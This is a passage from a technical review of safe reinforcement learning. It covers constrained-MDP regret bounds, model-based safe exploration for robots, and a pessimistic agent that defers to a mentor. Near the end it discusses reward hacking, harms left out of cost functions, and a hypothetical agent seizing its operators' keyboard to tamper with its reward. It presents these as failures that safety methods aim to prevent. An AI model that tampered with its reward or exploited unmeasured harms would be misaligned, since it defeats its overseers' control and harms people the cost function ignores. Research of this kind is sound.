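The total also subtracts safe episodes from unsafe ones, so an episode that is 2 below the limit cancels one that is 2 above it. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program can alternate between such episodes and still have a total violation of zero, and that researchers have seen this happen. If the cost is harm to patients, treating one patient mildly does not undo the harm to another. A stricter measure adds up only the amounts above the limit. OptPess-LP has a total of zero on this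 measure, and Liu and colleagues give no bound on it for OptPess-PrimalDual.

### DOPE: optimism about where actions lead

Liu and colleagues published no experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found its performance "singularly bad". Its regret kept rising linearly because the algorithm ran the baseline for very long stretches.

This follows from the formula. The streaming task has 21 states and 10 steps, so the penalty coefficient is 211. The researchers chose a baseline with an expected cost of 1, against a limit of 5. By the same best-case calculation as before, the program must run the baseline for more than 1.1 million episodes before it may try anything else.

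Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), keeps the reward bonus and the cost penalty and adds optimism about the dynamics. OptPess-LP evaluates every policy with a single set of transition probabilities, the observed frequencies. DOPE considers the whole set $\mathcal{P}_k$ of transition probabilities that the data leave plausible, and chooses a policy together with the most favourable member of that set:

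$$(\pi_k, P_k) = \arg\max_{\pi,\; P' \in \mathcal{P}_k} V^\pi(\bar r_k, P') \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(\bar c_k, P') \le \tau.$$

A favourable guess about the dynamics could make a costly policy seem safe, so Bura and colleagues made the penalty in $\bar c_k$ large enough to cover the most that a policy's cost could rise if the true dynamics replaced the favourable ones. A policy that passes the test under $P_k$ therefore also stays within the limit under the true dynamics. This lets DOPE be optimistic about where an action leads while remaining pessimistic about what the episode will cost.

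DOPE also uses a smaller penalty than OptPess-LP, which penalizes possible error about all $S$ next states. DOPE gives each next state's probability its own range, and if that state has never followed the action, its contribution to the penalty shrinks as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the streaming task, the buffer can change by only one packet per step, so most of the 21 levels never follow any given level. The regret bound improves by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, to $\frac{H^3}{\tau - c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK}$.

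Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms, averaging 20 runs of each, on the streaming task and on a ring of three states, where the program either moves to the next state or stays put. In the ring, only staying counts towards the limit, which is 3 per episode of six steps. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the limit in either task. DOPE's regret rose in a straight line while it ran the baseline, then flattened into the square-root curve that the theorem predicts. OptPess-LP's regret took much longer to flatten in the ring, and in the streaming task it was still rising in a straight line after DOPE's had flattened. OptCMDP's regret flattened first in the streaming task, but the algorithm broke the limit by a large amount. Starting DOPE from a less cautious baseline lowered its regret slightly.

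The researchers credit DOPE's second use of optimism. But DOPE also has a smaller penalty than OptPess-LP, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. The arithmetic for the streaming task suggests that the size of the penalty matters a great deal.

### Smaller penalties and better baselines

Yu and colleagues shrank the penalty further in DOPE+. If the program mispredicts the next state, the mistake matters only to the extent that the possible next states lead to different future costs. Bura and colleagues had allowed for a difference of up to $H$ at every step. Yu and colleagues proved that such differences cannot be large at every step of the same episode. The variances of the future cost add up to at most $2H^2$, where the cruder argument gives $H^3$. This lowers the regret bound to

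$$\frac{H^{2.5}}{\tau - c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK}$$

and shortens the baseline phase by a factor of $H$. If the slack is a fixed fraction of $H$, the bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ of the best that any algorithm can achieve. They also corrected a flaw in DOPE's proof. Its penalty can rise from one episode to the next, so the baseline might lose its certification after gaining it, and a slightly larger penalty rules this out.

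In five runs of 200,000 episodes on a three-state task with 30 steps, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE, and neither broke the limit. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the theorem's penalty includes a term of at least $10^4H^2S^2/N$. In this task, that term is still above 400 per step after 200,000 visits, although the cost of a step is at most 1. With that penalty the program would have followed its baseline throughout, so the experiment presumably used a smaller one. SafeOpt's users made the same compromise when they replaced the proven width of the ranges with a constant.

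All these algorithms store a separate count for every state, which is impractical when there are very many states. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead assume that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features of each state and action. Their algorithm obeys the limit in every episode, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. It runs the baseline only when it is too unsure of the baseline's safety, and they prove that the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of $K$. The regret bound still has the slack in its denominator. Kitamura and colleagues describe it as an open question whether the slack can be removed from the term that grows with $\sqrt{K}$.

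*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, by Zuo and Stradi (2026), goes a long way towards an answer by separating two kinds of slack. One is the slack $d$ of the baseline that the user happens to have. The other is $\rho$, the largest slack that any policy has, which may be much greater. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a better baseline. It makes an optimistic estimate of $\rho$ and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it has found, and stops once the second is at least half the first. It then uses the new baseline to pursue reward. Over $T$ episodes, and leaving out factors that depend on the size of the problem, its regret is at most about

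$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.01, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $T$ is a million. A bound of $\sqrt{T}/d$ gives 100,000, while the new bound gives $2{,}000 + 200$. A bad starting policy then adds a fixed amount to the bound instead of slowing all later learning. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that obeys the limit in every episode can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result is for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, a harder problem than the one OptPess-LP solves.

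An algorithm can also build in caution by changing the cost limit by a fixed margin before learning starts, instead of using a penalty that shrinks with data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) replaces the limit $b$ with $b - \Delta$ when the limit must be strictly obeyed, or with $b + \tau$ when small violations are acceptable.

### Safe on average

"Zero violation" in these theorems means that the policy for each episode has an expected cost within the limit. A single episode can cost far more. MA-OPS uses this freedom while it searches. Suppose the limit is 3, the baseline costs 2, and a new policy might cost as much as 5. The algorithm runs the baseline with probability two thirds and the new policy with probability one third, so the expected cost is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 5 = 3$. The limit holds on average over this random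 choice, but a third of the episodes may follow a policy that breaks it.

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) use an example with one state and two actions to show that the best policy under an average limit can be of this kind. Continuing gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state, while stopping ends the run with no further reward. Rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The aim is to maximize the total while keeping it at or below 1, so the same quantity serves as both reward and cost.

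A policy that sees only the current state must continue with the same probability $p$ every time. Its expected total $G$ satisfies $G = p(1+\gamma G)$, and setting $G$ to 1 gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $p$ is about 0.53. The program stops at once and earns nothing in 47% of runs, earns exactly 1 in 25%, and goes over the limit in the remaining 28%, with a total of at least 1.9. The average is exactly 1, so the policy is optimal and counts as safe.

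A program that remembers its total so far can sensibly continue once and then stop, earning exactly 1 every time. But memory alone does not close the loophole, because the erratic policy has the same average and is still just as optimal. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore also change the limit. They require the expected *excess* over the limit to be zero, so a run below the limit can no longer offset a run above it.

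Dragazis and Pacchiano's limit on each patient's outcome has a similar effect for single decisions. They measure regret against a policy that knows the drug's true average effects but must obey the same limit. So the reward a program gives up because patients vary unpredictably doesn't count as regret.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested both kinds of limit on a simulated car that has to reach goals, with a cost limit of 25 per run. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,000 runs after each training.

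| Quantity limited | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over 25 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The version that limited the average cost met its limit, yet more than a third of its runs went over 25, and the average cost of those runs was nearly twice the limit. Limiting the excess cut the share of such runs by about three quarters and lowered the reward by only 2%. Some runs still went over because the program works with learned estimates of the cost and the training method tolerates a small excess. Both versions had trained on a range of limits so that users could change the limit later. A version that limited the excess but trained only on the limit of 25 went over in 0.7% of runs, but its average reward fell to 30.1.

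## Robots with learned models of the world: ActSafe and SOOPER

DOPE learns by counting how often each action leads from one state to another. Counting doesn't work for most robots, because position, speed and joint angles vary continuously and a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. A robot can instead learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and generalizes to similar states. The asymmetric rule also requires an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.

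Let $\mu_n(s,a)$ be the next state that the model predicts after $n$ episodes, and $\sigma_n(s,a)$ its uncertainty. The plausible dynamics $\mathcal{F}_n$ are all the functions $f$ that stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of $\mu_n$. A policy $\pi$ has a different expected cost $J_c(\pi,f)$ under each of them, and its pessimistic cost is the highest:

$$\overline{C}_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

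### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm that starts from a set of policies the user knows to be safe. In the theoretical version, the algorithm adds a new policy to the set if it is close enough to a member. The member's pessimistic cost, plus the most that the difference in actions could add to it, must be within the limit $d$. SafeOpt expands its safe set in the same way, but with controller settings instead of whole policies. No one can compute such a set for a neural network policy with 750,000 parameters, so the practical version only requires that a policy's own pessimistic cost be within the limit.

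In the first stage, ActSafe ignores the task. It picks the safe policy that it expects to pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain, and the data from these episodes enlarge the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes it turns to reward and follows the asymmetric rule:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_r(\pi,f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi,f') \le d.$$

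The two estimates can use different dynamics. The program may assume a slippery floor to estimate cost and a firm one to estimate reward, although the floor can't be both. This is safe because the cost estimate is an upper bound whichever floor is real. The reward estimate may be unrealistic, but the program corrects it by trying the policy.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe stays within the limit in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. For this proof, the second stage uses pessimistic reward. The number of episodes the proof requires grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. The benchmark episodes have 1,000 steps, so the factor from episode length alone is at least $10^{18}$.

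For robots that see through a camera, ActSafe uses an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately. It treats the model as uncertain where their predictions disagree. Instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics, it adds a penalty, $\lambda\sigma_n$, to the cost of each step. The theorem does not cover these experiments because $\lambda$ was set by hand. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn that safety filters built on learned models can confidently classify dangerous situations as safe if the training data contained nothing like them.

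### Removing the pessimism

To find out whether pessimism was necessary, As and colleagues ran ActSafe on a simulated pendulum. The safety limit required that the pendulum's angular speed never exceed 6. ActSafe explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum upright.

ActSafe's safety cost stayed at zero throughout exploration. A version that used only the average prediction $\mu_n$ exceeded the safety limit, as did OPAX, an algorithm that seeks out uncertainty without enforcing one. Both then earned more reward than ActSafe.

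The larger tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 25 per episode. ActSafe exceeded it much less than three other algorithms. One of the three, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but had a much higher cost.

These comparisons leave out a warm-up of 200,000 steps, equal to 200 full episodes, in which the robot collected data and violations did not count. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network and no other knowledge. A real robot would need supervision during the warm-up, or would have to do it in a simulator. They tested the simulator option by training ActSafe in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps and then changing the motors and the floor. Without pessimism and an optimizer designed to stay within limits, ActSafe did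 not always remain safe after the change.

The safety limit sometimes made exploration faster. In a task where a cart must swing up a pole, ActSafe learned enough in one million steps of exploration to solve the task, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX spent part of its time in unsafe states irrelevant to the solution.

### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

ActSafe can perform arbitrarily badly at its task during the first stage, when it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that avoids a separate exploration stage. SOOPER starts with a conservative policy, the *prior policy*, which engineers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. ActSafe determines whether a policy is safe before an episode, but SOOPER checks every action during the episode and can hand control to the prior policy.

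The check adds the cost already spent in the episode, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action $a_t$ and follows the prior policy from then on. The robot takes the action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Here $Q_{c,n}$ is the pessimistic estimate, which includes a penalty for uncertainty at each step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. If the sum reaches the budget $d$, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

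Suppose the budget is 10, with no discounting. The robot has used 4, the prior policy would probably add 3, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The sum is 9, so the robot goes ahead. If the action uses 1 more and the other two numbers stay the same, the next sum is 10 and the prior policy takes over. In a later episode, data may have reduced the penalty to 1. The sum in the same situation is then 9, and the robot can continue.

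Every action that passes the check leaves enough of the budget to finish the episode with the prior policy. The check also handles the example of the car one metre from a brick wall, because the pessimistic estimate would include the cost of the crash while the car could still brake. SOOPER's guarantee covers only expected cost, as do those for OptPess-LP and DOPE. It also requires a prior policy that is safe under every model that is plausible given the initial evidence.

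The penalty that the proof requires is very large. Its coefficient is

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ depends on the largest possible cost of a step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the coefficient is 5,940. A prediction uncertainty of 0.001, a hundredth of the random disturbance, would then add almost 6 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1. In simulations with several values of the coefficient, Wendl and colleagues found that larger ones kept the robot within its limit more reliably and smaller ones earned more reward.

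### A simulation that ends at the handover

Between episodes, SOOPER trains its main policy without a cost limit, using its learned model as a simulator. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality, and the main policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point.

For example, a car might be able to take a shortcut between obstacles or drive around them. Completing the shortcut is worth 12, but the uncertainty there triggers a handover to the prior policy after the car has earned 3. The prior policy turns back and earns 4 more, for a total of 7. The longer route is worth 9 and needs no handover. If the simulation continued past the handover, the program would score the shortcut at 12 and choose it every time, although the real car would earn only 7. Ending the simulation at the handover lowers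 the shortcut's score to 7, so the program learns to take the longer route. If later data show that the shortcut is safe, the handover no longer occurs and the score rises to 12.

The ending gives the program a reason to avoid the handover only when it can safely do better than the prior policy. It also turns the limit into an ordinary difference in reward, so standard learning algorithms can train the policy. An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), also ends simulated runs early, but gives unsafe endings a fixed penalty. In its tests with penalties set by hand, larger penalties led to fewer violations but slower learning. SOOPER instead bases the value of the ending on the prior policy's performance.

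Wendl and colleagues tested a version without early endings on the cart and pole and on a simulated race car, and its costs stayed high. With early endings, costs fell and the robot needed the prior policy less and less often.

SOOPER adds a reward bonus proportional to $\sigma_n$ to encourage the robot to visit uncertain places. As in OptPess-LP, the bonus also helps to enlarge the safe set. The robot explores too little if the bonus is too small and wastes episodes if it is too large. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's average regret tends to zero, whereas the theorem for ActSafe covers only the policy it finds after exploring.

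### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks. They trained the prior policies under somewhat different physics from those of the test environment, so that the robots had something to correct. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of any other algorithm that did so. It also remained safe when the researchers added random errors of up to an eighth of the full control range to its actions.

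A robot with a simple emergency stop can also stay safe, but it learns less. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal a robot had to reach. SOOPER used a policy that had learned to reach the larger goal. SAILR, an earlier algorithm, started from the same policy but braked when it detected danger. Both stayed safe, and SOOPER learned faster. Two versions that learned their main policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

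The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its average cost limit throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. SOOPER also improved on a second prior policy, trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The car test is better evidence than the simulations that the method can handle delays and imperfect measurements, although the track and obstacles were simple.

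### Being optimistic about cost while learning

SOOPER needs a safe policy to start with. If none is available, or if violations during training do little harm, a designer can let a program explore less cautiously and require only the finished policy to be safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm, ORAC, that uses optimistic estimates of both cost and reward while exploring. The finished policy limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5% of episodes.

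They showed the benefit in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is $0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7$, so a limit on average cost permits it. A limit on the worst 5% of runs rules it out, so the best permitted policy takes the long route.

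WCSAC, a cautious algorithm, found the long route in 6 of 10 training runs. In the other four it took neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to an overestimate of the long route's cost. ORAC found the long route in all 10. With a 10% chance of a guard, WCSAC succeeded in 3 runs and ORAC in 8. In this case, optimism about cost reduced paralysis.

ORAC's advantage was smaller in robot navigation. One task set a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worse half of episodes. ORAC had a cost of 9.6 and a reward of 13.9, while WCSAC had a cost of 11.9 and a reward of 14.2. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes, both algorithms exceeded it, ORAC by more. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration.

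*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) keeps ORAC's optimism but restricts how far it can change an action. Its algorithm, COX-Q, first removes any part of the change that would increase cost or reduce reward in a region it considers unsafe. It then shortens the change so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. If 2 units of the cost limit remain and cost rises by 4 per unit of change, the action can change by at most half a unit. This calculation uses the average cost prediction, not a pessimistic one, so COX-Q can still exceed the limit when its predictions are too low. This happened early in training on navigation tasks where the robot rarely encountered a cost.

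Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars in traffic and tested each one in 2,000 runs. CAL, in the table, estimates cost conservatively and does not explore optimistically.

| Scenario | Algorithm | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
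| Intersection | CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

In training, COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events as ORAC in one scenario and less than half as many in the other two. ORAC had slightly fewer collisions when overtaking, but its car failed to reach the goal within 60 seconds in 44% of those runs. CAL was the safest of the three in training but had the most collisions in tests, so more dangerous exploration led to a safer final policy. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per scenario, so the small differences are unreliable. COX-Q still had more than a thousand unsafe events in each scenario, which is far too many for training on a public road.

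### Pessimism where it matters

Another approach is to be more pessimistic about some actions than others. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the future cost of an action, to overestimate that cost. But if every action looks about equally dangerous, the program can't tell which change would make it safer. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the overestimate on actions whose cost is uncertain, and doubles its weight where the predicted cost is above average. They call this critic the uncertain safety critic.

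| Task | Cost threshold | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The uncertain critic had a lower average cost on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four, but its average cost was above the threshold on four tasks. Bethell and colleagues report that it cut the cost on CarButton1 by nearly 40% compared with a program that had no safety critic, though its cost on that task was 8% higher than the conservative critic's. Their method balances reward and cost better in most of these tests, but does not reliably enforce a limit.

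### Harms that the cost function leaves out

Wendl and colleagues claim that a separate objective and limit prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through harmful behaviour that its designers did not want. The claim is partly right. If a designer instead subtracts a weighted penalty for harm from the reward, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm. Under a separate limit, no reward can justify average harm above that limit. But harm within the limit still goes unpenalised. With the Safety Gym limit of 25 per episode, a robot that can save time by crossing a hazard zone has an incentive to use the whole allowance.

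A more serious problem is that the limit covers only the harms that the cost function measures. The race car incurs a cost for leaving the track area and for hitting a tyre. The cost of hitting a tyre is the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at half the speed incurs a quarter of the cost. Hitting a person standing between the tyres would add no cost. In the navigation tasks, the collision cost depends on whether the robot is touching any vase, so touching two at once incurs the same cost as touching one. The cost in SOOPER's humanoid walking task covers only joint positions, so a fall that keeps every joint within its range adds no cost. In their own humanoid task, As and colleagues did include a cost for falls.

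Pessimism does not protect against these omissions, because $\sigma_n$ measures uncertainty about the next state and the cost that the designer defined. A program can correctly predict with certainty that hitting the person has a cost of zero. The quadrotor crashed for a similar reason before Berkenkamp and colleagues limited its rotation. Separating the objective from the limit gives designers a place to put such a correction, but they first have to notice the omission.

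## An agent that is pessimistic about everything and can ask a mentor

The race car's cost function would not count a collision with a person because its designers never listed that harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid harms that nobody has listed. The agent is pessimistic about its reward, since it has an objective but no separate limit. It treats anything that has never happened before as a possible disaster, and it can pass any decision to a *mentor*, which may be a human or a program already known to be safe. The agent is a mathematical ideal that assumes vast computing power, and nobody has built it.

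### Choosing the best worst case

A *world-model* predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a countable collection $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models, such as every one that a computer program can express, and gives each a prior weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The setting is harsher than a Markov decision process, because the same situation may never recur and a mistake may be permanent. At each step, the agent does the following:

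1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the latest observation and reward well gain weight.
2. It keeps the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Call the kept set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
3. For each policy $\pi$, it calculates the value $V_\nu^\pi$ in every kept model $\nu$. This is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
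4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi .$$

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or go through a gate that nobody has ever opened.

| World-model | Weight | Value of usual route | Value of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the gate leads to a shortcut | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: like A, with heavier traffic everywhere | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
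| C: like A until the gate opens, then no reward ever again | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.9$, the robot keeps A and B. The gate's worst value is 0.7 and the usual route's is 0.5, so the robot opens the gate. With $\beta = 0.97$, it also keeps C, the gate's worst value drops to 0, and the robot takes the usual route. Model C doesn't specify what goes wrong, so the robot would avoid the gate whether opening it might flood a cellar or let out a dangerous dog.

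### Letting the mentor go first

The robot can disprove C only by opening the gate, which its rule forbids. An agent with only this rule would therefore stay on the usual route forever, even if A were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem for agents that average over their models. An agent with a "dogmatic prior" strongly expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it may never learn to act well.

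In SafeOpt and OptPess-LP, optimism about reward or a search for information leads the learner to try untested options. Cohen and Hutter adapted their rule from an optimistic agent that assumes its most favorable model is true, replacing the maximum over models with a minimum. That removed the agent's reason to explore, so they left exploration to the mentor.

The agent keeps a second set of weights over *mentor-models*, the policies that the mentor might be following, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights. Let $X$ be the value of following the drawn mentor-model in the drawn world, $Y$ the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy, and $Z$ a random positive number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the action if

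$$X > Y + Z \quad \text{or} \quad Y = 0.$$

With $\beta = 0.97$, the robot's $Y$ is 0.5. If it draws world-model A and a mentor-model that opens the gate, $X$ is 0.9 and the robot defers when $Z$ is below 0.4, which happens a fifth of the time. If the mentor opens the gate and a reward follows, C drops out, the gate's worst value rises to 0.7, and the robot can use the gate from then on. If the mentor keeps leaving the gate shut, mentor-models that open it lose weight and the robot asks less often.

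The agent is still somewhat optimistic, since the world it draws can be a favourable one. But this only affects whether the agent or the mentor chooses the action. SOOPER's backup policy takes over to prevent harm, whereas this mentor also tries things the agent will not try by itself.

### The safety theorem

An *event* $E$ is any set of histories that end in an action, such as all those in which the robot has just opened the gate. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $w(\mu)$ its prior weight. Let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and let $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. The theorem requires that $\mathcal{M}$ contain every world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and that a program can recognize $E$ within those limits, using only a per-step share of the time. Then, with probability at least

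$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, at any point in its life. If $E$ ever happens, the mentor took the action that first made it happen.

Model C shows why. $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so evidence from before $E$ cannot change their relative weights. While $\mu_E$ is in the kept set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent takes another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers to the mentor. The models outside the kept set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ stays in the set as long as its own weight exceeds $1-\beta$. $\mu_E$ can drop out only if misleading data reduce the true model's weight, and the chance that this weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$.

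The same argument covers at once every event whose $c_E$ is above a given value, so designers do not have to specify which catastrophes to prevent.

### The performance theorem

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about the long run, both with probability 1. Let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy, $h_{<t}$ the history before step $t$, and $\theta_t$ the probability that the agent defers at step $t$. Then

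$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_t \to 0.$$

In the long run, then, the agent's own policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and the agent hardly ever asks. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is at step $t$, so it doesn't count opportunities lost earlier. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, and the second doesn't imply that the agent ever stops asking. If $\theta_t$ were $1/t$, the agent would ask about 14 times in its first million steps and continue forever, though less and less often.

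### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the true world is one of the models in $\mathcal{M}$. Cohen and Hutter consider this harmless if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable world, but a program that could actually run would need a far smaller collection. If that collection left out the true world, Bayes' rule would still concentrate the weight on the least bad of the wrong models, and the agent could be confident and mistaken. The performance theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. Otherwise the condition $Y = 0$ might keep recurring.

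The safety theorem protects people only if the mentor is safe. Once the mentor has opened the gate, opening it is no longer unprecedented, and the agent may do it whenever it expects that to increase its reward. Cohen and Hutter need the mentor to be very unlikely to cause a disaster, but not to recognize one in advance. A human supervisor might fail to veto a strange sequence of fifty steps because they don't see that it ends in disaster, but they would be very unlikely to carry out that sequence by accident.

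The theorem also concerns actions that make $E$ true immediately. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) points out that "this action will probably cause a catastrophe later" is itself an event. But recognizing such an event may take more computation than the theorem allows.

He also argues informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose operators in Oxford type in the agent's rewards. The data fit equally well with reward depending on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses. Under the second explanation, seizing the keyboard yields a high reward. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would be dissatisfied. This would close a loophole that no cost function covers, provided that the first explanation stays in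 the kept set.

### Objections about computation

Cohen and Hutter include an algorithm that approximates the agent, but it lists every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With two possibilities for each, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are about $10^{414}$ sequences. They say that better approximations of Bayesian reasoning would also make pessimism practical. Cohen suggests training an adversary to find a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. His 2023 thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, develops a faster Gaussian process method because his agents need to estimate uncertainty with less computation. None of this work shows that the guarantee would still hold for an approximate agent.

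Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference in their work on asking for help by assuming that an action the mentor has shown to be safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Their program therefore only has to measure how similar two situations are. In later work on irreversible dynamics, they acknowledge that the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

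### How unusual is unprecedented?

Almost every moment is the first of its kind under some description. The theorem accounts for this with $c_E$, which is larger for events that are simple to describe. If each extra bit of program length halves a model's weight, an event that adds 30 bits has a $c_E$ of about one in a billion. A 99% guarantee then requires $\beta$ to be within about $10^{-11}$ of 1, even if $w(\mu)$ is close to 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor for a long time can raise $w(\mu)$ but not $c_E$, because no evidence separates $\mu$ from $\mu_E$ before $E$ happens.

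Such an agent may be paralysed. In his post, Cohen writes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust, although he expects that a much lower $\beta$ would be enough to prevent the keyboard takeover. Simple new events also never run out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets. Many of these events are harmless, and some, such as a new cure, would be welcome.

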